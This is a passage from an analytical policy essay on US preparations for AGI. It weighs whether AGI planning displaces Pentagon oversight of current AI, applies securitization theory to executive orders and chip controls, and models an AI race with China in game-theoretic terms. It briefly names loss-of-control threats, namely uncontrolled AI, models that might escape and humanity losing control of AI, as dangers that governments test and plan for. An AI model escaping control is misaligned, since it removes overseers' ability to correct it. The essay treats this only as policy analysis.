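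Their causal claim is weaker. They attribute the decline in standards to the arms race and existential risk together, but the two have different effects. Fear of losing to China is an obvious reason to hurry a system into service, while fear of losing control of AI could just as easily be a reason to delay it. Khlaaf and Myers West quote Vice President Vance saying that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future, and they argue that vague talk of alignment made it easier to dismiss safety in this way. That may be true, but Vance's remark doesn't suggest that existential risk had distracted him.

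The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues more broadly that the promise of AGI skews debates about how AI already affects society. That may be true of public debate, but whether that promise has changed what happens inside the Pentagon depends on what resources oversight needs and what else competes for them.

### What displacement would require

Diversion of staff, money or attention can happen only if the supply is more or less fixed and AGI work draws on the same supply. Suppose a group of testers spends P hours a year on present systems, and their employer adds A hours of AGI work. The displacement rate, d, is the number of hours that present systems lose for each hour of AGI work:

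d = (fall in P) / A

If the employer hires nobody and takes all the time from work on present systems, d is 1. If it hires new people or takes the time from unrelated work, d is 0. It can be negative, for example if Congress, out of concern about AGI, funds a laboratory that also tests today's models.

Competition for money is currently the least likely way for attention to AGI to displace work on present military AI problems. The Pentagon's AGI committee has no budget of its own, and Congress funds CAISI through the Commerce Department's spending bill, so cutting that funding would not automatically free money for military testing.

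The committee doesn't take up much official time either. If each of its thirteen members spent a full day on each of seven meetings, the total would be 91 working days over almost two years, or about 0.4 of a working year. Even with d at 1, that is far less than the seven working years lost every year to the seven unfilled posts at the Pentagon's Responsible AI office. The members' time is unusually valuable, though, and their staff would have to prepare the papers. LawAI points out that such committees have sometimes prompted real action at the Pentagon but can also become box-ticking exercises, in which case this one would still divert very little time.

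Attention to AGI more plausibly displaces work on present military AI problems by competing for experts, because few people can test advanced AI and many employers want them. The Institute for Progress's plan for CAISI would pay for 184 staff. If one in twenty of them would otherwise have taken a job in military AI oversight, the Pentagon would lose about nine people, more than enough to fill its seven vacancies. This could happen even if both budgets grew. But CAISI tests current models, so some of what those nine people learned there would still help the Pentagon.

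Two things can also rise and fall together without one causing the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the investment then made people worry about where AI was heading. In the military case, rapid progress in AI likewise gives officials both a reason to think about AGI and hundreds of new systems to oversee. That alone could explain why a testing office becomes overworked in the same year that a new AGI committee appears.

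The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* disagrees with the critics and recommends assuming that claims of distraction are generally false. CAISI supports this somewhat, since it grew out of concern about advanced AI and now helps fix models that people already use. But one institution is not enough to establish a general rule, and an office with three employees could still lose one of them to an AGI study.

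### What the auditors found at the Pentagon

The best evidence on present military AI comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examined how the Pentagon carries out its policy of "Responsible AI", meaning trustworthy AI that people use lawfully and ethically. Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. They thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

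The Pentagon already has plans for overseeing these systems. It adopted ethical principles in 2020 and published an implementation plan with 64 tasks in 2022. By April 2026, 29 of those tasks were still unfinished.

The council that should coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration might have helped with. For instance, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn from others while it built its own oversight system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council is meeting again, but it has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thinks it could lapse again.

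Auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI policy. Four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. GAO warns that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The answers date from summer 2025, though GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026. Even so, these gaps should concern a large organisation that is rushing to use AI.

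AGI was not among the reasons that officials gave, as this table shows.

| Problem | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|
| The council stopped meeting | Other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management |
| Seven of ten Responsible AI posts were empty | A restructuring, during which the office was unlikely to hire |

The toolkit and the risk-management effort both concerned AI that agencies already had, so in this case one kind of work on present AI displaced another.

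The dates also make it very unlikely that the AGI committee was to blame. Congress ordered the committee in December 2025, four months after the council resumed meeting. The restructuring followed an August 2025 decision, also made before the committee existed, to have the Pentagon's chief AI office report to the official in charge of research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary.

The Pentagon's difficulty defining and identifying its AI workforce goes back even further. GAO had recommended that it set a timeline for doing so. In August 2024 the Pentagon promised to assign job codes by September 2026 and said it needed more money to finish the work. A year later, it had sent GAO no further information.

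GAO's findings do not rule out attention to AGI as a cause. The auditors were not investigating it, and an official explaining a missed meeting would be unlikely to cite his superiors' interest in superintelligence. A general fascination with AGI could also make routine oversight seem less important without leaving any record. But a critic who blames AGI for the empty posts needs some evidence that it contributed, and so far the documented causes are enough to explain the vacancies.

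The push to adopt AI competes with present military AI problems for attention more seriously than AGI does. The January 2026 strategy directed the department to move faster and to use models without company restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. Officials described the Responsible AI division's task as speeding up adoption, partly through rigorous testing and partly by removing policy barriers. The division has only three employees, so time spent removing barriers leaves them less time for testing.

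Horowitz and Kahn could answer that good oversight helps adoption, because soldiers won't rely on a system they don't trust. The Pentagon has officially taken this view since 2022. The view is probably right over several years, but over a few months a commander can usually field a system sooner by testing it less.

### The defence act's duties on present AI

The defence act that created the AGI committee also ordered a team to assess the Pentagon's current AI models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) describes the team's duties.

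The chief AI officer leads the team, which has to write a common framework for assessing models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The team also has to decide how demanding an assessment should be, given the risks of each use. This is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West want. However, the act lets the Pentagon decide how much risk is acceptable, and they would want that decision to be public.

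The Pentagon had to set up the team by June 1, 2026, and must finish the framework by June 1, 2027. It then has until January 1, 2028, to assess every major AI system. If 100 systems qualified, it would have to assess about 14 a month. The team continues until the end of 2030, three years after the AGI committee expires.

A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so a targeting tool with 200 trained operators would be exempt from the compulsory assessment, however dangerous its mistakes. This gap has nothing to do with AGI, and Congress could close it by extending the definition to all systems that help select targets, regardless of how many people use them.

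On paper, the programme for present AI has more duties and a longer life than the AGI committee, but the committee has more senior members. Displacement could happen through the chief AI officer, who belongs to both groups. In January 2027 the Pentagon must name the organisations that will lead on each type of AI application and, by the end of the month, deliver the AGI committee's report. If the chief AI officer's staff have to work on both, forecasting AGI will take time away from the assessments.

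### What the survey experiments can show

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim directly, though on members of the public. Their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

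Depending on their group, participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

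The table shows the effect of seeing the existential-risk headlines compared with seeing no headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
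| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If existential risk distracted people from immediate harms, the effects on their views of those harms should be negative. Nearly all the effects are positive, though most are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The exception came in the second experiment, where the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people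 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. It is weak evidence about the Pentagon, mainly because participants could rate both kinds of harm highly without having to choose between them. An official with one vacancy has to choose between hiring an AGI forecaster and a test engineer, and might leave one problem unattended even if she is equally worried about both.

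The participants also read a few headlines once, while a government department responds to laws, budgets and superiors over several years. The immediate harms in the survey were mostly civilian, and we can infer little from someone's worry about job losses about whether an Air Force office will test its target-recognition software.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, reaches a similar judgement. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but considers it an open question how institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention are affected. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

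### How to find out

A direct test would compare Pentagon offices that receive AGI tasks with similar offices that don't. Before and after the AGI work begins, an auditor would record the hours each office's staff spend on AGI, the hours they spend testing or monitoring present systems, and the number of assessments they complete. If the offices with AGI tasks completed ten fewer assessments in the following year and the others completed six fewer, the best estimate would be that AGI work displaced four assessments and something else, such as a hiring freeze, explained the other six.

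The comparison would be imperfect, because the Pentagon might give AGI tasks to its most capable offices, or to those with the most spare time. Personnel records would help, since they could show whether people who joined AGI projects came from oversight jobs and whether anyone replaced them. Budget records could show whether the department had moved money out of testing accounts. To study expertise, researchers could ask CAISI's recruits which other job offers they had turned down.

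The size of the harm matters as well as the number of hours. At the CNAS rate, filling the seven vacant posts for five years would cost about $12 million. Diversion alone would produce the $2 billion side cost in the earlier example only if AGI planning caused every vacancy and the empty posts did more than 160 times as much damage as filling them would cost. Damage that large is conceivable, because one unlawful strike or compromised network could be extremely expensive. But in that case, the Pentagon should fill the posts whatever it decides about AGI.

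GAO could collect some of this information with little extra work. The agency plans to check whether the Pentagon has acted on GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. It could ask at the same time how many hours the chief AI officer's staff spent on the AGI committee's report, and which assessments they postponed to write it.

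## How AGI became a security issue and what that changes

Critics also object to how governments make decisions about AGI once they class it as a security matter. Even if the Pentagon had the staff and money to fill every oversight post and test every system on schedule, Washington could still be making those decisions in secret, by presidential order and with too little debate.

### From issue to emergency

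Scholars working together in Copenhagen in the 1990s developed the theory of securitization, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitization starts when someone with authority, usually a political leader or senior official, claims that something threatens the survival of the state or something else people value. The three scholars call this a "securitizing move" because it succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim. That audience may be the public, a legislature or a small circle of officials. If it accepts the claim, leaders can take measures that would normally break the rules of politics, such as bypassing the legislature, suspending a legal right or hiding a programme from the public.

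American policy after September 11 followed these steps closely. President Bush described terrorism as a threat to the country's way of life, and Congress and most of the public agreed. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks, and his administration secretly began wiretapping without warrants.

For Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, an issue is securitized once its audience takes the threat seriously enough for leaders to be able to justify exceptional measures, whether or not they take any. This makes securitization easy to allege and hard to disprove. A stricter definition that counts only exceptional measures actually taken is easier to check.

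The theory also applies whether or not the threat is real. An accurate warning can lead to emergency powers just as an exaggerated one can, so showing that AGI is overhyped, or that it is dangerous, doesn't settle whether anyone has securitized it. Lindsay uses "securitization" more loosely, for the incentives people have to overhype a technology. His example is cybersecurity, where experts have dwelt on catastrophic cyberwar although espionage is much more common.

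The three scholars usually preferred ordinary politics and saw security as a failure to handle a problem in the normal way. In ordinary politics, opponents can question the evidence, propose something cheaper and vote out the people responsible. An emergency gives them less time to do this, and secrecy limits the information they have. Leaders can also use a threat to make their critics look disloyal. The scholars accepted that securitization can win attention for a neglected problem and is sometimes unavoidable, as when a country faces an aggressor that won't bargain. But in the long run they wanted to move issues back into normal debate.

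### How the threat reached Washington

Alarm about Chinese AI came before alarm about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the alarm about Chinese AI to 2017, when Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared. The commission called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

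The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. Transformer, citing WIRED, reports that the key work was done by several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission.

After the release of ChatGPT that November, leading members of the administration worried more about AGI itself. Transformer identifies three ideas that became popular in policy circles:

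- short timelines, meaning that AGI was imminent
- fast takeoff, meaning that it would arrive suddenly
- decisive strategic advantage, meaning that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance

Three beliefs about AGI are much more alarming together than separately: that it is near, that it will arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage. If AGI were decades away, Congress would have time to hold hearings and write laws. If it arrived gradually, a country that fell behind could see what was happening and catch up. If being first brought no lasting advantage, coming second might cost a lot of money but wouldn't threaten the country's survival. Someone who holds all three beliefs sees a deadline, a point of no return and a threat to the state, which is close to the pattern Buzan and his colleagues found in successful claims about security.

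Two essays from 2024 spread the argument. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". This is a clear example of a securitizing move, although Aschenbrenner held no public office and needed officials to repeat it.

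Transformer also reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and agencies. The grants are documented, but it is an inference that they changed what officials believed, since the foundation may have funded people who already agreed with it. Transformer discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder, which would more likely make its coverage of the grants too gentle than too harsh.

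The US government imposed the chip controls a month before ChatGPT appeared, so the concern about AGI that followed ChatGPT's release cannot have caused them. Some of the officials involved may already have been thinking about AGI, though.

### Whether the audience accepted it

Biden's senior officials largely accepted the claim. In October 2023 Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. This is probably the best example of an exceptional measure in American AI policy, though a mild one, because the law already existed and the companies only had to supply information.

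President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. His advisers disagreed about AGI. Sriram Krishnan called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, another adviser, defined winning the AI race as getting the world to run on American technology. Congress has also been cautious, ignoring the call for a Manhattan Project and ordering the creation of a committee.

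Washington has been much readier to accept that China's AI is a threat than that AGI is. Buzan and his colleagues offer a reason. They observed that claims about security work best when the threat is to a limited group, such as a nation, because rivalry with another group strengthens people's sense of belonging. Claims about threats to all of humanity have usually had less effect. This pattern favors the claim that "China will get AGI first" over the claim that "nobody will be able to control AGI." The two claims also call for different measures, since officials who accept only the first have a reason to hurry but no reason to test American models for signs that they might escape.

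### Who gained

Several companies and investors have used the supposed race with China as an argument for things they wanted. Transformer documents their advertisements, submissions and donations well, but the effects and motives are harder to establish.

| What is documented | What remains inference |
|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025, telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale had a $249 million Pentagon deal. | That such warnings won the contracts. Scale got this one in 2022, before the advertisement. |
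| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California bill on safety testing, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". | That the campaign killed the bill. Governor Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, that the bill singled out large models regardless of how people used them. |
| OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and in support of every proposal. | That OpenAI didn't believe what it wrote, or that it changed the plan. |
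| Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power, then started a fund that invests in both and now manages over $1.5 billion. | That he wrote the essay to make money. He may have invested because he believed it. |
| A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates. | How many votes in Congress it has changed. |

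Federal lobbying reports would help only a little, because companies have to list the bills they lobbied on and the agencies they lobbied, but not the arguments they used.

Most of this evidence is about China, and little of it is about AGI. The clearest exception is from 2017, when, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. The story supports the critics' view of the industry's motives, but one of the officials was not persuaded and concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

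The industry's interests conflict too, though each company may be using security arguments for its own purposes. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided. Lindsay suspects AI companies of asking for safety rules that would burden smaller competitors, but Andreessen Horowitz spent money to stop such rules.

### The "super intelligence" order

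On September 29, President Trump issued the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, throughout the executive branch. Researchers normally reserve that term for hypothetical machines far more capable than people. If alarming language by itself expands a government's powers, the renaming should have had some effect.

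Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a passage of the order under which officials "will not acknowledge the usage" of "AI" in any applicable setting. But the order sets no date for the switch, and documents already issued keep their titles. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found that some agencies still wrote "AI" more than two months later, even though Trump had called people who don't use the new term "the enemy".

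The change of name had almost no legal effect. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are. For now, SI keeps AI's legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, probably including ordinary spam filters.

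The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) summarises the announcement, which included a new logo, a new web address and a promise of "decisive military superiority across every domain". The announcement also promised that existing programmes and partnerships would continue uninterrupted, but it mentioned no new money. Only Congress can appropriate funds, so an executive order can't provide any. The first full Pentagon budget request since the renaming, for fiscal 2028, will be a better test of whether the new name helps the office get more money.

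Spending on the office's main product, the Maven Smart System, was already rising before Trump's order. The system helps commanders combine intelligence and direct operations. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) attributes much of its growth this year to an instruction from Pentagon leaders, given months before the order, to make it a permanent programme.

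The office became less open. Its redesigned website names only the head and the principal deputy, fewer officials than earlier versions named. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who runs Maven. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said reorganising is normal but who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". The renaming may have had little to do with the change, though. An anonymous source said several senior posts were empty, so the office may have had fewer names to publish.

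The experiment has a serious weakness as a test of securitization, because Trump didn't present the technology as a threat. He told reporters that it is "not artificial, it's super", adding that it might sometimes be "too super" and that the country had to be a little careful. His staff linked the new name to keeping ahead of America's adversaries, but the message was mostly promotional. The order is therefore good evidence that a name alone changes little, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a president tells the public that the nation's survival is at stake.

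The new name could still matter later. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of SI, which Congress would have to approve. If Congress created emergency powers over "super intelligence" while the current definition applied, those powers would cover almost all software that makes predictions. Because of the order, officials who want a plan for actual superintelligence also need another name for it. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

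### Secrecy and presidential discretion

The best evidence of growing secrecy comes from a different order, which Trump signed in June 2026. According to a summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the order directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks for AI models and to prioritise cyber defence that uses AI. CAISI has meanwhile stopped publishing its research.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. A detailed public test of how well models attack power stations would give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models to pass it. But if a test is secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether it is any good, or check Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that officials mistake general ability for safety. Agencies could avoid much of this problem by keeping the test questions secret and publishing the method, the models tested and the overall results.

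The critics' second fear is that treating AGI as a security issue gives presidents too much freedom to act alone. The AI Now Institute argues that both Biden and Trump have used executive authority, along with investment and a refusal to regulate, to push American companies ahead in a race to AGI. Presidents can issue executive orders quickly, but their successors can cancel them just as quickly, as Trump did with Biden's, so companies and agencies can't rely on them for long.

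Presidents use executive orders for routine business, however, so issuing one isn't necessarily an exceptional measure. The June order looks more like ordinary bargaining. An earlier draft asked companies to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release, and the final version asked for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A president acting in an emergency would be unlikely to accept a third of the time. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* refers to "new national security considerations", but it also presents refusing to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation as an achievement. Officials can evidently treat AI as a security matter without claiming that the country's survival is at risk.

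The Commerce Department put its 2022 chip controls into effect within days and took public comments afterwards. Most regulators have to seek comments first. Export-control law allows the department to take them later, and this is fairly common, but in this case calling chips a security matter reduced the public's chance to object.

### Large firms and closed debate

Critics also complain that talk of AGI favours the biggest companies. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI sustains investment in ever larger models, and that only a few firms have the data, computing power and customers to build them. If AGI is imminent and decisive, a government has little reason to break up those firms or wait for smaller ones.

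The institute compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars trying to advance AI generally, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate the field, and the programme missed its goals. The institute calls the programme a universally acknowledged failure, which is a little strong, since it also paid for early work on self-driving vehicles and parallel computers. The episode shows that fear of a rival can lead a government to fund an overambitious programme, and that officials can cut one back when the results disappoint.

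Some kinds of preparation favour large firms. Only a few companies can afford a large security department or a team to deal with government testers, so requiring the same precautions of every company would help those few keep out competitors. The government could limit this effect by applying the rules only to the most capable models and paying for the testing itself, which an enlarged CAISI could do.

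The last of the alleged harms is that appeals to AGI shut down debate. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Schmidt, who dismissed worries about data-centre emissions by saying that people aren't organised to solve the climate problem anyway, so the best hope is to build AGI and let it find an answer. An argument like this can justify almost any present harm. It resembles the insurance argument with an enormous L, except that the large number is a benefit instead of a loss.

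Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents for a say in whether schools use facial recognition. The institute also worries that such people will have little standing if the main question becomes how to survive or win AGI, because engineers and security officials would then be seen as the experts. The same could happen inside the armed forces, where a sergeant who knows that a targeting tool fails in dust may struggle to be heard when the discussion is about superintelligence.

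Lindsay makes a similar point about the military. He lists "normal" problems that excitement about AGI tends to hide, including commanders who expect too much of AI, officers who lose the habit of thinking for themselves, and wars that drag on because AI failed to win them quickly. He also puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, because he thinks computers don't care about anything and so can't supply the judgement that war requires. The list is valuable even if his forecast is wrong. But a program can break into a country's power grid without caring about anything, so his argument gives little reason to discount several of the dangers Mitre wants to plan for.

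Lindsay's criticism of a book by Henry Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie is less fair. He notes that they expect AI to bring both order and chaos, and certainty and ignorance, and argues that anything follows from a contradiction. Some of the passages he quotes do conflict. Others describe alternative outcomes, such as humanity losing control of AI or one country dominating everyone else, and it is consistent to think that either could happen.

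In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Milton Mueller (2025) calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Distraction is the diversion problem again, but distortion could lead a government to regulate current AI badly even if it gave it plenty of attention. For example, a law that based duties on how close a model was to general intelligence would miss a narrow program that picks bombing targets.

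The claim that debate has closed is hard to support. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, a Tech Policy Press article whose author considers AGI a distraction from better-defined goals, cites a survey from early 2025 in which 77 percent of AI researchers preferred designing systems with acceptable risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. Their views were public, and Trump's own advisers soon expressed similar doubts. Critics have a stronger case when they say that AGI narrows the options people consider. The AI Now Institute describes a debate limited to whether to speed AI up or slow it down, which leaves out questions such as who should own it and where people should be able to refuse it.

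### Why security agencies are involved anyway

Advocates of preparation can reply that security agencies have expertise nobody else has. A tester has to know which details are secret to find out whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, and sharing those details with most people is illegal. Intelligence agencies are also the only ones likely to learn of a hidden foreign AGI programme. A civilian office could do much of the remaining work, but the Pentagon has requested $1.8 billion for AI in a single year, 180 times CAISI's maximum budget for 2026. Someone who wants AI tested soon may therefore have good reason to work through the Pentagon.

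The drawback of Pentagon funding is that an agency whose job is to win wars will naturally ask how a model could help it win them, and may pay less attention to hospitals or schools. A civilian office that borrows specialists with security clearances would get most of the expertise with less of this bias.

Some AI threats are clearly security threats. Foreign spies may steal model weights, and hackers already use AI. Governments would do better to specify which capabilities belong with security agencies and leave the rest of AI to ordinary regulators. For example, a model that can attack a power grid may need secret tests, but a model from the same company that writes school reports does not.

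Nuclear weapons show that security agencies can handle an issue that remains partly open to politics. Governments built the weapons in extreme secrecy, yet the United States and China have both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has argued that a "nuclear taboo", a widely shared sense that using the weapons would be wrong, helps explain why nobody has used one since 1945. Scholars still dispute how much the taboo mattered compared with fear of retaliation. The treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, and a similar pace could be too slow if AGI arrives soon.

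The most persuasive reply is that governments can plan without emergency powers, and that planning may make those powers less likely to be abused. Officials who meet a crisis without a plan will probably take whatever authority they can find. If officials wrote the playbooks that Egan and colleagues recommend, Congress could examine them without the pressure of a crisis, remove the parts it disliked and require an outside review after any emergency. But a ready-made plan also makes a drastic step easier to take, so this reply works only if someone outside the executive branch can read the plan.

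### Which preparations qualify

Most of what the United States has done to prepare for AGI isn't securitization by the strict definition. The closest measures are the 2022 chip controls, Biden's reporting rule (which Trump revoked), and two proposals that nobody has carried out.

| Measure | Did its backers claim a threat to survival? | Exceptional step | Securitization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing | Some did | None. Congress funds it and companies cooperate voluntarily | No |
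| Pentagon steering committee | Some did | None. It rests on an ordinary law that expires in 2027 | No |
| War games and written plans | Often | None, if legislators can see the plans | No |
| June 2026 order | No, only security "considerations" | Classified benchmarks | No, but it adds secrecy |
| "Super intelligence" renaming | No | None | No |
| Chip controls, 2022 | Partly | Rules in force before the public could comment | Partly |
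| Biden's reporting rule, 2023 | Partly | A wartime law used to demand test results | Partly, until Trump revoked it |
| Crash programme for AGI | Yes | Priority over other customers for supplies | A move that Congress did not accept |
| Nationalising AGI development | Yes | Government control of private companies | Yes, if anyone did it |

Under the looser definition, securitization requires only that officials could now justify exceptional measures. By that standard, Washington may have securitized Chinese AI, though probably not AGI itself. That would be a reason to worry about how preparations might be used later, even if they are harmless today.

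Beall's suggestion that the government prepare options for nationalising AGI development is the hardest case, because the options would cost little to draw up but would be drastic to use. Suppose an unnecessary takeover of the leading laboratories would do $200 billion of damage. If having a plan ready raised the chance of such a mistake by 1 percentage point, it would add $2 billion to D. In the earlier example, with p at 10 percent, an increase of about 0.3 points would cancel the net benefit of the whole $84 million-a-year programme. A good plan might equally lower the chance, for instance by requiring evidence that officials in a hurry would have skipped.

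Congress could make emergency powers over AI companies more likely to be temporary by deciding now how they would end. Under the National Emergencies Act, a president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress generally needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to end one over a veto, so some emergencies have lasted for decades. Congress could instead pass a law that ends any emergency control of an AI company after, say, 60 days unless both houses vote to continue it. This would put the burden on the people who want the power.

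## Does preparing for AGI feed a race with China?

Chinese officials who learn that the Pentagon has a committee on AGI can't easily tell whether Washington wants to protect itself against someone else's AGI or build its own first. If they assume the worst, and American officials assume the worst about their response, the two countries may end up in a race that neither wanted, a problem known as the security dilemma. Even a small increase in risk matters a great deal to the insurance argument, because in the earlier example a rise of about 0.06 percentage points in the chance of disruption cancelled the benefit of the whole programme.

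In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when countries can't tell each other's defensive steps from offensive ones, because a cautious neighbour then has to prepare for an attack. In a volume she wrote with colleagues, commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that AI makes these steps even harder to tell apart. Governments could count missiles, but progress in AI is mostly hidden in code, data and private computing clusters.

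### A race in four numbers

Suppose two states each decide whether to race for AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other faces the same ones.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Both states do best if both hold back. Racing alone brings some advantage, but it is expensive and dangerous. The worst outcome for a state is to hold back while its rival races.

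Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 3q. Racing has an expected payoff of 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if

3q > 1 + q, or q > 0.5

A state that is 60 percent sure its rival will hold back expects a payoff of 1.8 from holding back and 1.6 from racing, so it holds back. At 40 percent, it expects 1.2 from holding back and 1.4 from racing, so it races. Suppose China's leaders start at 60 percent and a secretive American programme lowers their confidence to 40 percent. They will race, even though they would have preferred that nobody did, and American officials who see them racing will conclude that the programme was wise.

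Now suppose both governments believe that the winner takes all, which raises the prize for racing alone from 2 to 4. The expected payoff from racing becomes 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, which is always one more than the 3q from restraint. Both states race and get 1 each, although each could have had 3 if both had held back. Trust no longer helps, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still race to get 4 instead of 3. The belief that the winner takes all is enough to create the race, even if the technology is the same in both games.

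Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found the same switch in a more detailed model. Each country chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either has rushed, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as an uncontrolled AI or a war. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival rushes has a chance x, below 50 percent, of finishing first anyway. Rushing is always best when

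(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by rushing while its rival doesn't. Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 40, and rushing raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. The gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12, so both countries rush unless the shared loss is more than 12. If second place is worth 90 instead, a shared loss above 2 makes mutual restraint stable.

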